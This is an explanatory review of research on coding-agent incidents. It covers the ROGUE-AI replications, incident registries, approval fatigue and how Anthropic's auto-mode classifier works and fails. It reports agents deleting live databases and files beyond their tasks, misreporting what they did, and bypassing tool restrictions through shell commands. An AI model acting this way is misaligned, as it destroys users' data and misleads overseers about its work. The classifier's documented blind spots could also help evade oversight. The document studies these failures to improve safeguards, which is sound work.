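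The method treats each report as a claim about what caused the harm. AI agents extract the claimed cause and build an offline copy of the situation with invented data, plus a control that is identical except that it lacks that cause. Scripts then test both versions. A reckless script must cause the harm in the first version and be unable to cause it in the control. Finally, the models under test do the task, and ordinary code inspects the files or database rows afterwards, because agents often misreport what they have done.

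In the Replit version, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search function during a code freeze. A file in the project explains that the preview, test and live versions share one database. The project's tests recreate the table of executives in that database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the shared-database sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

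This is good evidence that a shared database is enough to cause such a loss, but weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin, whose agent apparently ran a different command. The real platform had a similar hazard, though. The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee to run a test without deleting a database.

Across all 108 replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the controls. The paper also reports reproducing 89% of the replications, but it counts a replication as reproduced if a single session caused harm, and it includes later rounds in which the researchers tried older or weaker models, allowed more steps or restored missing details. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced a little over half.

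No person took part in these sessions, though some tests of defenses included a simulated user. The 18% to 33% is therefore a failure rate for unattended runs, but only for runs that lead straight to a known trap. The rate in ordinary work must be far lower. ROGUE-AI had no comparison group with someone watching, so it cannot show how much riskier runs are when no one is there. It does show that the trap matters a great deal, since differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 2% for differences between models.

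The researchers also tested two commercial products, Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (using GPT-5.6-sol), on ten of the replications, all involving destructive actions. Both ran unattended and without approval prompts. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, and all six failures came from the same replication. In that replication, the agent copies files whose contents are stored in Apple's iCloud and then deletes the originals. The copies are empty placeholders, but they pass the check the user asked for.

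Neither product failed in the Replit replication, where both models asked for permission because of the freeze, or in a version of the Terraform deletion with an old state file. This is thin evidence because each product had only three sessions, and an agent that fails half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of completing three sessions without a failure. The Terraform case is also hard to replicate because the original deletion came out of an hour of back-and-forth in which Grigorev supplied the archive himself. The researchers say that a replication has to guess at such context when reports omit it.

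Still, these results count against the idea that leaving a current agent alone with a dangerous set-up usually ends in disaster. They also show that there are some hazards that agents fail to avoid every time.

The sessions that went wrong help explain why a question from the agent might not have been enough. Wang, Alam and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read output that revealed the hazard, but it never named the hazard in its own text before acting. An agent in that position could still ask, "May I run the tests?", but it could not warn the user that the tests would empty the live database.

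Users may also approve a harmful step because they requested it. The researchers returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions, changed one thing, and let the same model choose again. In 63 sessions, removing either the task's request for the step or the pressure in the task at least halved the harm.

Reminding the agent of its rules did little. In the replications that each model failed most often, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. Repeating the relevant rule in the user's message reduced this to 67% to 80%. A note after each tool output that stated both the hazard and its consequence worked much better, cutting harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for the other models. Lemkin's freeze was a rule like those repeated in the user's message. The equivalent of the note would have been a message that the command would empty his live database.

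User confirmation and a defense that tracks where data comes from worked best. With a simulated user who approved only what the task called for, none of the five models caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. But confirmation left more work unfinished. GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defense. The simulated user was also a better judge than many real users, because it never mistook a destructive command for part of the job, as Grigorev did when his agent proposed terraform destroy.

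## What larger collections of reports say about supervision

Several research groups have collected hundreds of reports of agent failures and labeled each one by cause. Unlike a handful of famous cases, a large collection could in principle show whether agents do more damage when people supervise them less. The most useful labels so far record whether users had turned off approval and how independently the agent acted, but few reports mention whether anyone was watching.

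### Approval in 290 reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for bypass mode.) The researchers gathered reports from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report problems with software. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a catalog of security flaws (11). Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37.

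Only 158 of the 290 reports are incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 are weaknesses, or flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm. To label the causes, the researchers read 100 reports and wrote definitions. They then had an AI agent label all 290, reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions.

Causes were traced to the model in 168 reports, to the agent's software in 218, and to the user's review of the agent's requests in 105. A report can have several causes. In 80 of those 105 reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the permission prompt did not tell them what they needed to know. These two figures add up to 111, so at least six reports had both problems.

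A request to run `python3 setup.py` seems routine to most programmers, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts like this one lead users to approve everything.

Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, but the agent's software was a factor far more often. In 77 reports, restrictions on the agent's built-in tools did not cover shell commands, so an agent that could not delete a file with its own tool could still run `rm`. In 52, a filter checked the wording of commands and missed what they would do. Permissions also outlast the reason for granting them. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

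A user may be present even when an agent's actions are approved automatically. Grigorev was at his computer while his agent ran in bypass mode. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the affected user had noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Most of these users were probably at or near their computers, although "immediately" might also describe someone who had been away and noticed the harm as soon as they returned.

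Noticing harm immediately is often too late to prevent it, as a smaller study illustrates. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public GitHub issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the agent's action began. People noticed during the action in nine episodes, so someone was evidently following the run in at least those nine. They noticed afterwards but before further effects in five, and only after damage had occurred in 16. Yan chose well-documented cases, so these counts are not rates.

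Many of these people believed they had protected themselves. In 17 of the 30 episodes, the control they relied on existed, but they could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one specific tool. The agent edited the files through shell commands instead, so the rules never loaded. The user noticed a corrupted file days later, after it had reached their backups.

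### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* covers a wider range of events. Its 487 records, disclosed between 2022 and 2026, include accidents, real attacks, and demonstrations by security researchers that harmed no one. The compilers found 602 candidates through 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates, and kept only records with a source they could fetch and quote. One curator made the final decisions on labels. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the check was not independent.

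Each record has one of four autonomy labels. An assistant responds to a user's request without taking charge of a continuing task. An approval-gated copilot takes consequential actions only after explicit confirmation. Within a task a user delegated, a semi-autonomous system takes several consequential actions without approval for each. A fully autonomous system, such as a bot that selects and publishes posts in a continuous loop, acts with no human check at the time. The compilers also record "realized harm", which requires a real person or organization to have suffered a consequence.

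Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share with realized harm is 8% for both assistants and approval-gated copilots, 24% for semi-autonomous systems, and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These are percentages of published records, not of runs, so they don't show that danger increases sevenfold when people stop approving actions. For example, if a researcher publishes ten harmless demonstrations of attacks on copilots, the copilots' percentage falls even though they have become no safer.

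Most of the difference comes from how the events became public. Across all 487 records, 92 of the 110 attacks and attempts seen in the wild involved realized harm, as did 87 of the 92 "safety failures", which had no attacker. Only two of the 199 flaws that researchers or vendors disclosed responsibly and three of the 86 research demonstrations did. In the group of 336, disclosures and demonstrations make up 92% of both the assistant and the approval-gated records, compared with 69% of the semi-autonomous and 44% of the fully autonomous ones.

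### What standardization does

Standardization estimates how the four autonomy groups would compare if each had the same mixture of accidents, attacks, disclosures and demonstrations. Within each autonomy group, the calculation finds the share of records that are harmful for each route to publication, then averages the four shares using the same weights for every group. The registry's compilers took the weights from the full catalog, where 110 of 487 records (22.6%) come from the wild, 92 (18.9%) are safety failures, 199 (40.9%) are responsible disclosures and 86 (17.7%) are demonstrations.

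The compilers report how many of the 336 records in each cell involved realized harm, so readers can follow the calculation on the same systems that produced the rise from 8% to 54%.

| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure, no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
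| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| Share with harm | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Share after standardization | 35% | 41% | 33% | 43% |

For semi-autonomous systems, harm occurred in 69% of the cases from the wild, 94% of the safety failures and none of the rest. The standardized share of cases with harm is 0.226 × 69% + 0.189 × 94%, or about 33%. For fully autonomous systems, the four rows contribute 22.6, 15.3, 2.0 and 2.9 percentage points, for a total of about 43%.

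The compilers made this calculation for the full catalog and got 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The steep rise disappears in both versions, and semi-autonomous systems have the lowest percentage.

These numbers are not evidence that autonomy is harmless either. The approval-gated figure of 41% in the table depends almost entirely on two records, one from the wild and one safety failure. If the safety failure had been a near miss, the figure would have been 23%.

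A deeper problem is that once all four groups have the same mixture of safety failures and demonstrations, their percentages of harmful cases can hardly differ. Regardless of autonomy, nearly every safety failure in the catalog involves harm and nearly every demonstration does not. If fully autonomous agents really did have more accidents, the catalog would contain more safety failures for them, and standardization would remove that difference.

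For these reasons, the compilers decline to infer any effect of autonomy. They don't know how many systems of each kind were in use, and they have no pairs of similar systems that differ only in autonomy. They say the breakdown by disclosure route is meant to diagnose how the collection came together, not to serve as a causal adjustment. Enkrypt AI writes on the registry's website, *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

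### What the autonomy labels leave out

The safety failures row is the most relevant to accidental deletions because those failures involved no attacker. It contains 38 records: four for assistants, one for an approval-gated copilot, 17 for semi-autonomous systems and 16 for fully autonomous ones. The low count for approval-gated copilots may not be strong evidence that asking for approval prevents accidents.

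Supervision may well help, but the way the compilers assign labels exaggerates the contrast. They label each incident by the highest level of independence the agent showed during it, whatever the product's usual settings. Suppose an agent asks for approval before running most commands but deletes a folder with an exempt command. Because it acted without approval when it deleted the folder, the compilers would probably label the incident "semi-autonomous", even though the user had approval prompts switched on. As *The Agent Incident Registry* notes, people also seldom report controls that worked, so the number of accidents that approval prevented is unknown.

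The labels also don't record whether a person was present. The compilers give the Replit deletion as their example of a semi-autonomous event because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each. Lemkin talked with the agent over many days, but the label would be the same whether or not he was at his desk when the agent deleted the database.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into two levels of autonomy. At the low level, the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes. At the high level, the agent takes the lead, and the user only delegates the task, approves the agent's proposals or observes the results. An agent that proposes each action and waits for approval could therefore count as highly autonomous in this study but fall into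 the second-lowest group in the registry.

The team classified 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242, including the Replit deletion, as high autonomy. The collection includes chatbots that posed as therapists and smart speakers that played music at 2 am, so the low-autonomy majority is not evidence against supervision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no inference from the sizes of the groups. They considered finer labels, but reports rarely document approval requirements or background operation consistently enough to support them.

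Their two databases also have little overlap. The team checked for incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, but only six in both. Other incidents are presumably missing from both databases.

Other collections have similar gaps. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started with 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed 547 safety failures, 134 of which involved destructive operations. The study recorded the type of task each user had set, but it did not try to trace failures to the wording of prompts because users often leave their exact prompts out of public reports. Instead, it recorded visible signs of autonomy, such as write access and the use of terminal commands. These show what the agent was able to do but not whether its user was watching.

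The catalog behind the ROGUE-AI replications addresses approval more directly. It has 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 of them involved no attacker. The most common cause among the 72 was a wrong target (23), such as the wrong database or folder. The second was "unchecked authority" (21), meaning a high-impact action for which a human process would have required confirmation, a limit or narrower access. Such a check could be missing whether or not the user is present. Wang, Alam and colleagues also found that reports seldom include the conversation before the harmful action, where a reader would look for signs that the user was present.

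Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing reporting processes do not collect enough information to understand agent incidents. They gave user prompts as an example of what investigators need.

### From a share of incidents to a relative risk

Researchers can calculate the relative risk of unattended operation without the run count that a per-run rate requires. They only need to know what share of incidents and what share of all runs were unattended. Epidemiologists similarly compare the share of smokers among patients with the share in the population.

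As before, u is the unattended share of incidents and s the unattended share of runs. If there are I incidents in N runs, the per-run rate is u·I / (s·N) for unattended runs and (1 − u)·I / ((1 − s)·N) for attended ones. When the first is divided by the second, I and N cancel:

Relative risk = [u / (1 − u)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]

The two expressions in brackets are odds. If 60% of incidents and 20% of runs are unattended, the odds are 1.5 and 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives 6, so unattended runs are six times as risky as attended ones.

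Of the registry's 38 safety failures, 16 (42%) involved fully autonomous systems. Whether these systems were more accident-prone than others depends on their share of agent use. They were equally accident-prone if they accounted for 42% of use, but about 14 times as accident-prone if they accounted for 5%.

No collection provides u for coding agents. The nearest substitute is automatic approval, which Zhong and colleagues recorded. Using it in the same formula gives the risk of running in bypass mode relative to other sessions, not the risk of leaving an agent unattended.

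Of the 290 reports, 80 involved automatic approval and 210 did not, which gives odds of 0.38. If 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, the odds among sessions are 1 to 3, or 0.33. Dividing 0.38 by 0.33 gives about 1.1, so bypass mode would be barely riskier than the alternatives.

But most of the 290 reports may contain nothing useful about approval. If we count only the 105 in which the user's review played a part, 80 had automatic approval and 25 did not, which raises the odds to 3.2 and the ratio to 9.6. The same 80 reports can make bypass mode look almost harmless or nearly ten times as dangerous, depending on which other reports are counted.

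### Why the range is so wide

The gap between 1.1 and 9.6 comes from the other 185 reports. The lower estimate assumes that none of them involved automatic approval. That is unlikely, because someone who writes in to complain about a deleted folder may not think to mention a setting they changed weeks earlier. The ratio grows quickly if some of the silent reports did involve it:

| Automatic approval among the other 185 reports | Share of all 290 reports | Estimated ratio |
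|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1.1 |
| A quarter (46) | 43% | 2.3 |
| Half (93) | 60% | 4.4 |
| The same proportion as in the 105 (141) | 76% | 9.6 |
| All | 91% | 32 |

The higher estimate has the opposite fault. The 105 reports cover only cases where users had no prompt or had one that told them too little. They leave out cases where approval prompts were on but the agent caused damage through an action that needed no approval. There could be many of these, because Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent write to any file in the project by default. Adding them to the comparison group, where they belong, would lower the ratio.

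The two shares also describe different populations. The 25% applies to Claude Code, which accounts for only a third of the reports, and users of other products may turn off approval more or less often. The reports span two years, during which habits and default settings changed. The lower estimate would rise from 1.1 to 3.4 if the typical share of sessions in bypass mode was 10%, and fall to about 0.6 if it was 40%, which would make bypass mode appear safer than asking for approval.

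The collection also includes 132 reports that are not confirmed incidents. A report of a flaw in a command filter, for example, should not count as a failed run, because the researcher who found it has not lost any files. If all 80 cases of automatic approval were among the 158 confirmed incidents, the odds would be 80 to 78 and the lower estimate would be 3.1. If the 80 cases were spread evenly over incidents, exploits and weaknesses, the lower estimate would stay at 1.1.

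All these figures rest on the assumption that failures in bypass mode are as likely to become public as other failures. They also count all sessions equally, although people may choose bypass mode for longer jobs, which give an agent more opportunities to delete something. The collections therefore cannot show whether bypass mode is slightly or much riskier than having the agent ask for permission. They show even less about the risk of leaving an agent unattended, because bypass users include both people who watch every command and people who are asleep.

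Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting from complete sessions instead of complaints. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding-agent sessions, including ones in which nothing went wrong. They found 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted. About 90% of these episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage to a system.

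The incident collections lack this kind of denominator. However, Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. Nobody is there to object during an unattended run, so an agent could delete a database overnight and they would not count it unless the developer returned to the session and complained.

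## Does approving each action prevent damage?

Requiring approval stops a dangerous action only if four conditions hold: the agent's software asks about the action, the prompt shows why it is dangerous, the user reads the prompt, and the user refuses. If each condition holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones hold, requiring approval stops about two-thirds of dangerous actions (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and at 50% it stops one in 16.

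### Where approvals fail

Many users let the agent run some commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python. These permissions are nearly equivalent, since a Python program can delete a folder as easily as a shell command can. People with such a rule still get prompts for other actions, so they may believe that the agent asks before doing anything dangerous.

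When a prompt does appear, it may not reveal the danger. Most prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line, which Wang and colleagues consider the least informative form. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete the results of an old build and rebuild. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. In one of the paper's two sample projects it removes the build folder, and in the other it removes the source code and its entire history. The prompt would look the same in both. This weakness also appears in 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

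The danger can also come from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine. Grigorev faced a similar problem, because `terraform destroy` became dangerous only when the agent unpacked his old state file.

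Users often do not read approval prompts closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

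In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 clicked "Always Allow" to get rid of them. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and they warn software makers not to mistake repeated approvals for a lasting preference.

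Finally, people may read a prompt, understand it and still approve it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people to approve or refuse every action of a simulated personal assistant. The prompts were in plain language, yet 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, a deletion that was not part of its assignment.

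### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

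The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow from these figures:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
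|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that got past the classifier, so they were a poor backup for it.

The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of all Claude Code permission prompts, so late in a session the testers were refusing dangerous commands only slightly more often than users refuse prompts of any kind.

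This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving many harmless requests. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, part of the decline may reflect differences between people rather than fatigue.

The experiment probably underestimates how careful people are with their own systems. The testers worked in a disposable environment and could lose no data of their own, so they had little reason to fear a deletion. But they may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. It is also unclear how much programming they knew. The announcement describes them as professional testers, while the caption of its chart, which the developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, calls them developers.

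### Other evidence of fatigue

Independent researchers have found a similar pattern in code review, although over months rather than minutes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from coding agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%.

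Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and do not claim to have shown that habit caused the change.

A company blog post, ScaleX's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, reports results from an online game in which players have one minute to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Over more than 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats, and fatigue set in before the minute was up. Time pressure makes the game harder than real work, but the players knew to look for threats, which a programmer in the middle of a task may forget to do.

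High approval rates are the most widely quoted sign of fatigue, but they are weak evidence of it because careful users would also approve most prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts.

When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times as often as they reject a single action. They evidently read and evaluate plans. Some of those rejections must be about design rather than safety, and a plan to clean up a database may not mention the command that deletes its contents. Still, users see a plan once, while they are thinking about the task, so they are more likely to notice a warning there than in a request to approve a single action.

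### What losing the approver would cost

The catch rate from the experiment gives an estimate of how much more damage would occur if nobody approved anything. Suppose that agents put D dangerous commands to their users, who catch a share c of them. Then D × (1 − c) get through. If the agents stop asking and nothing replaces the users, all D get through. The increase is therefore:

D ÷ [D × (1 − c)] = 1 / (1 − c)

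With c = 0.136, the factor is 1/0.864, or about 1.16. In the experiment, 1,053 commands would have got through instead of 910. The factor is about 1.20 early in a session and 1.05 after 50 prompts.

This effect is small compared with the rise in reports. Even if every user had switched from approving each action to letting agents act without approval, the number of dangerous commands getting through would have risen by only 16%. For the same switch to cause a fivefold rise, users would have had to be catching 80% of dangerous commands before it.

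The effect on the per-run rate could be even smaller, because some agents try again after a refusal. If an agent makes two dangerous attempts in one run, and the user independently has a 13.6% chance of catching each, the user catches both less than 2% of the time. Removing the user would increase the number of damaged runs by only about 2%.

These calculations assume that agents attempt the same things whether or not they have to ask for approval. But an agent that never waits for approval can do more in an hour, which gives it more opportunities to cause damage. The calculations also cover only the loss of approval, not the damage a person might prevent by watching the agent and stopping it.

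### How auto mode decides

When people switch from approving each action to auto mode, they are no longer asked about most actions because a classifier checks them instead. In this experiment, the classifier was far better at this than people were. Without it, 1,053 commands would have gone through instead of 116, about nine times as many. The success of auto mode is therefore no evidence that agents are safe in bypass mode, where nothing replaces the user's check.

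Auto mode always allows some actions, including reading and searching files and anything a narrow allow-rule covers. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because users can review those edits afterwards through version control. Shell commands and most other actions go to the classifier. Claude Code ignores very broad allow-rules in this mode, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

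The classifier first applies a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. It therefore lacks some useful facts. If an agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier may be unable to tell where the agent got the job's name.

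When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a script started the run and nobody is there to ask, the run stops. But scripted runs use the classifier only if someone chooses it, because they still start in Manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

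### What auto mode misses

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and it missed about nine of them (17%). With a sample this small, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

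Independent tests with vague instructions produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cleaning up old files, that left the target or scale of the action unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that edits to project files, which never reach the classifier, made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Among the actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far.

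In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%), which is hardly better than guessing. Codex's checker missed 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and the checker in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, missed 28 of 35.

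| Dangerous actions in the test | Missed by auto mode | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands swapped into prompts | 11% | Not reported |
| Real overeager actions, March 2026 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Vague tasks, April 2026, all actions | 81% | Not reported |
| Vague tasks, April 2026, actions the classifier examined | 70% | 32% |
| Vague tasks, November 2026 | 54% | 37% |

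The classifier often lacked the information to judge the vague tasks correctly. In one of them, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the classifier approves. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands.

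When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of wrongly blocked actions fell from 42% to 2%. When they reran the tasks from the beginning with the rules included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This is a best case, because the researchers wrote the rules from the answer key. But it suggests that a user can prevent some damage by writing a clear request before leaving an agent unattended.

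It also points to an advantage people have over the classifier. A user who forgot to mention the colleague's files may well recognize them in an approval prompt. Neither group of researchers tested this, because no person took part in the approvals.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database scored 7 out of 10. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, the agent caused harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

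The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all runs, so even their ratio may not reflect the relative danger of the two modes. Suppose both modes have the same number of sessions, 63 in each are seriously harmful, and the safety system flags all of those. If it also flags 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. The percentages could also overstate the relative danger of auto mode if its sessions tend to be longer, because each one would give the agent more chances to do harm.

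Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in those months, and those who chose auto mode may have had different jobs, habits or projects. Some of the manual sessions may have gone wrong because a broad allow-rule suppressed the prompt, in which case nobody approved the harmful action. The grader was a model that had to judge what the user had asked for, and mistakes in that same judgment caused most of the classifier's misses in March.

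Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome because it was defending a new default for its own product. None of these problems shows that the result is wrong, and it agrees with the controlled experiment. But the comparison had no group in bypass mode, even though a quarter of interactive sessions start that way, so it cannot show how much harm occurs when neither a person nor a model checks the agent's actions.

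### Agents with no check at all

Wu, Chen and colleagues included runs without any approval in their test of 682 programming tasks where the obvious way to carry out the request causes harm, such as deleting data or leaking a password. An agent running on the model GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks with no check and 14.8% with auto mode. Removing the check therefore multiplied the rate of harm by about 1.3, far less than the factor of nine in Anthropic's experiment.

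In a second set of 102 tasks, the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The agent caused harm in 71.6% of these tasks without a check and in 62.7% with auto mode. A classifier that reads only the command has trouble detecting harm hidden in a tool, just as a person would.

These numbers do not exactly measure Anthropic's product, because the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. The runs without approval also used different agent software, and many of the tasks involved planted instructions rather than accidents. The results still suggest that the choice of agent can affect the rate of harm more than the check does. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, caused harm in 52.7% of the first set of tasks when it ran without approval, well over twice the rate of GLM-5.3-Flash.

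The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox first and shows a second model what changed, and that model decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. Harm fell to 6.7% in the first set of tasks and 7.8% in the second. In the second set, the approving model blocked 61.8% of harmless commands when it wasn't shown what had changed and 1.0% when it was. Caper cannot undo a request to an outside service, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database, so it cuts the sandbox off from the network.

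### What careful reviewers can do

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode, which relies on a classifier, is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The average tester in the experiment is a poor guide to how an engineer would behave when asked about a database the business depends on.

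People did much better than 13.6% in other experiments. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised that share to 56.7%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps raised it to 67.5%. A fourth version used the same facts as the log but put their combined consequence into one statement, such as that the attachment came from raw invoices. Volunteers who saw that version refused 75.8%.

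Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last gain, from the log to the statement of consequences, might be due to chance because each version had only 20 participants. People with the fullest prompt also approved slightly fewer safe requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

In Yan's experiment, the 34 people who had to approve all 18 of the assistant's actions blocked, on average, 59.6% of the seven that went beyond its assignment. This may understate their judgment, because some probably welcomed the extra help. For example, 30 of them approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the actions that went beyond the assignment.

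For another group in the same experiment, a model allowed eight of the actions and left the participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants saw far fewer prompts but blocked those seven actions only 53.9% of the time. Asking less often did not make them more careful, although a session of about 11 minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter.

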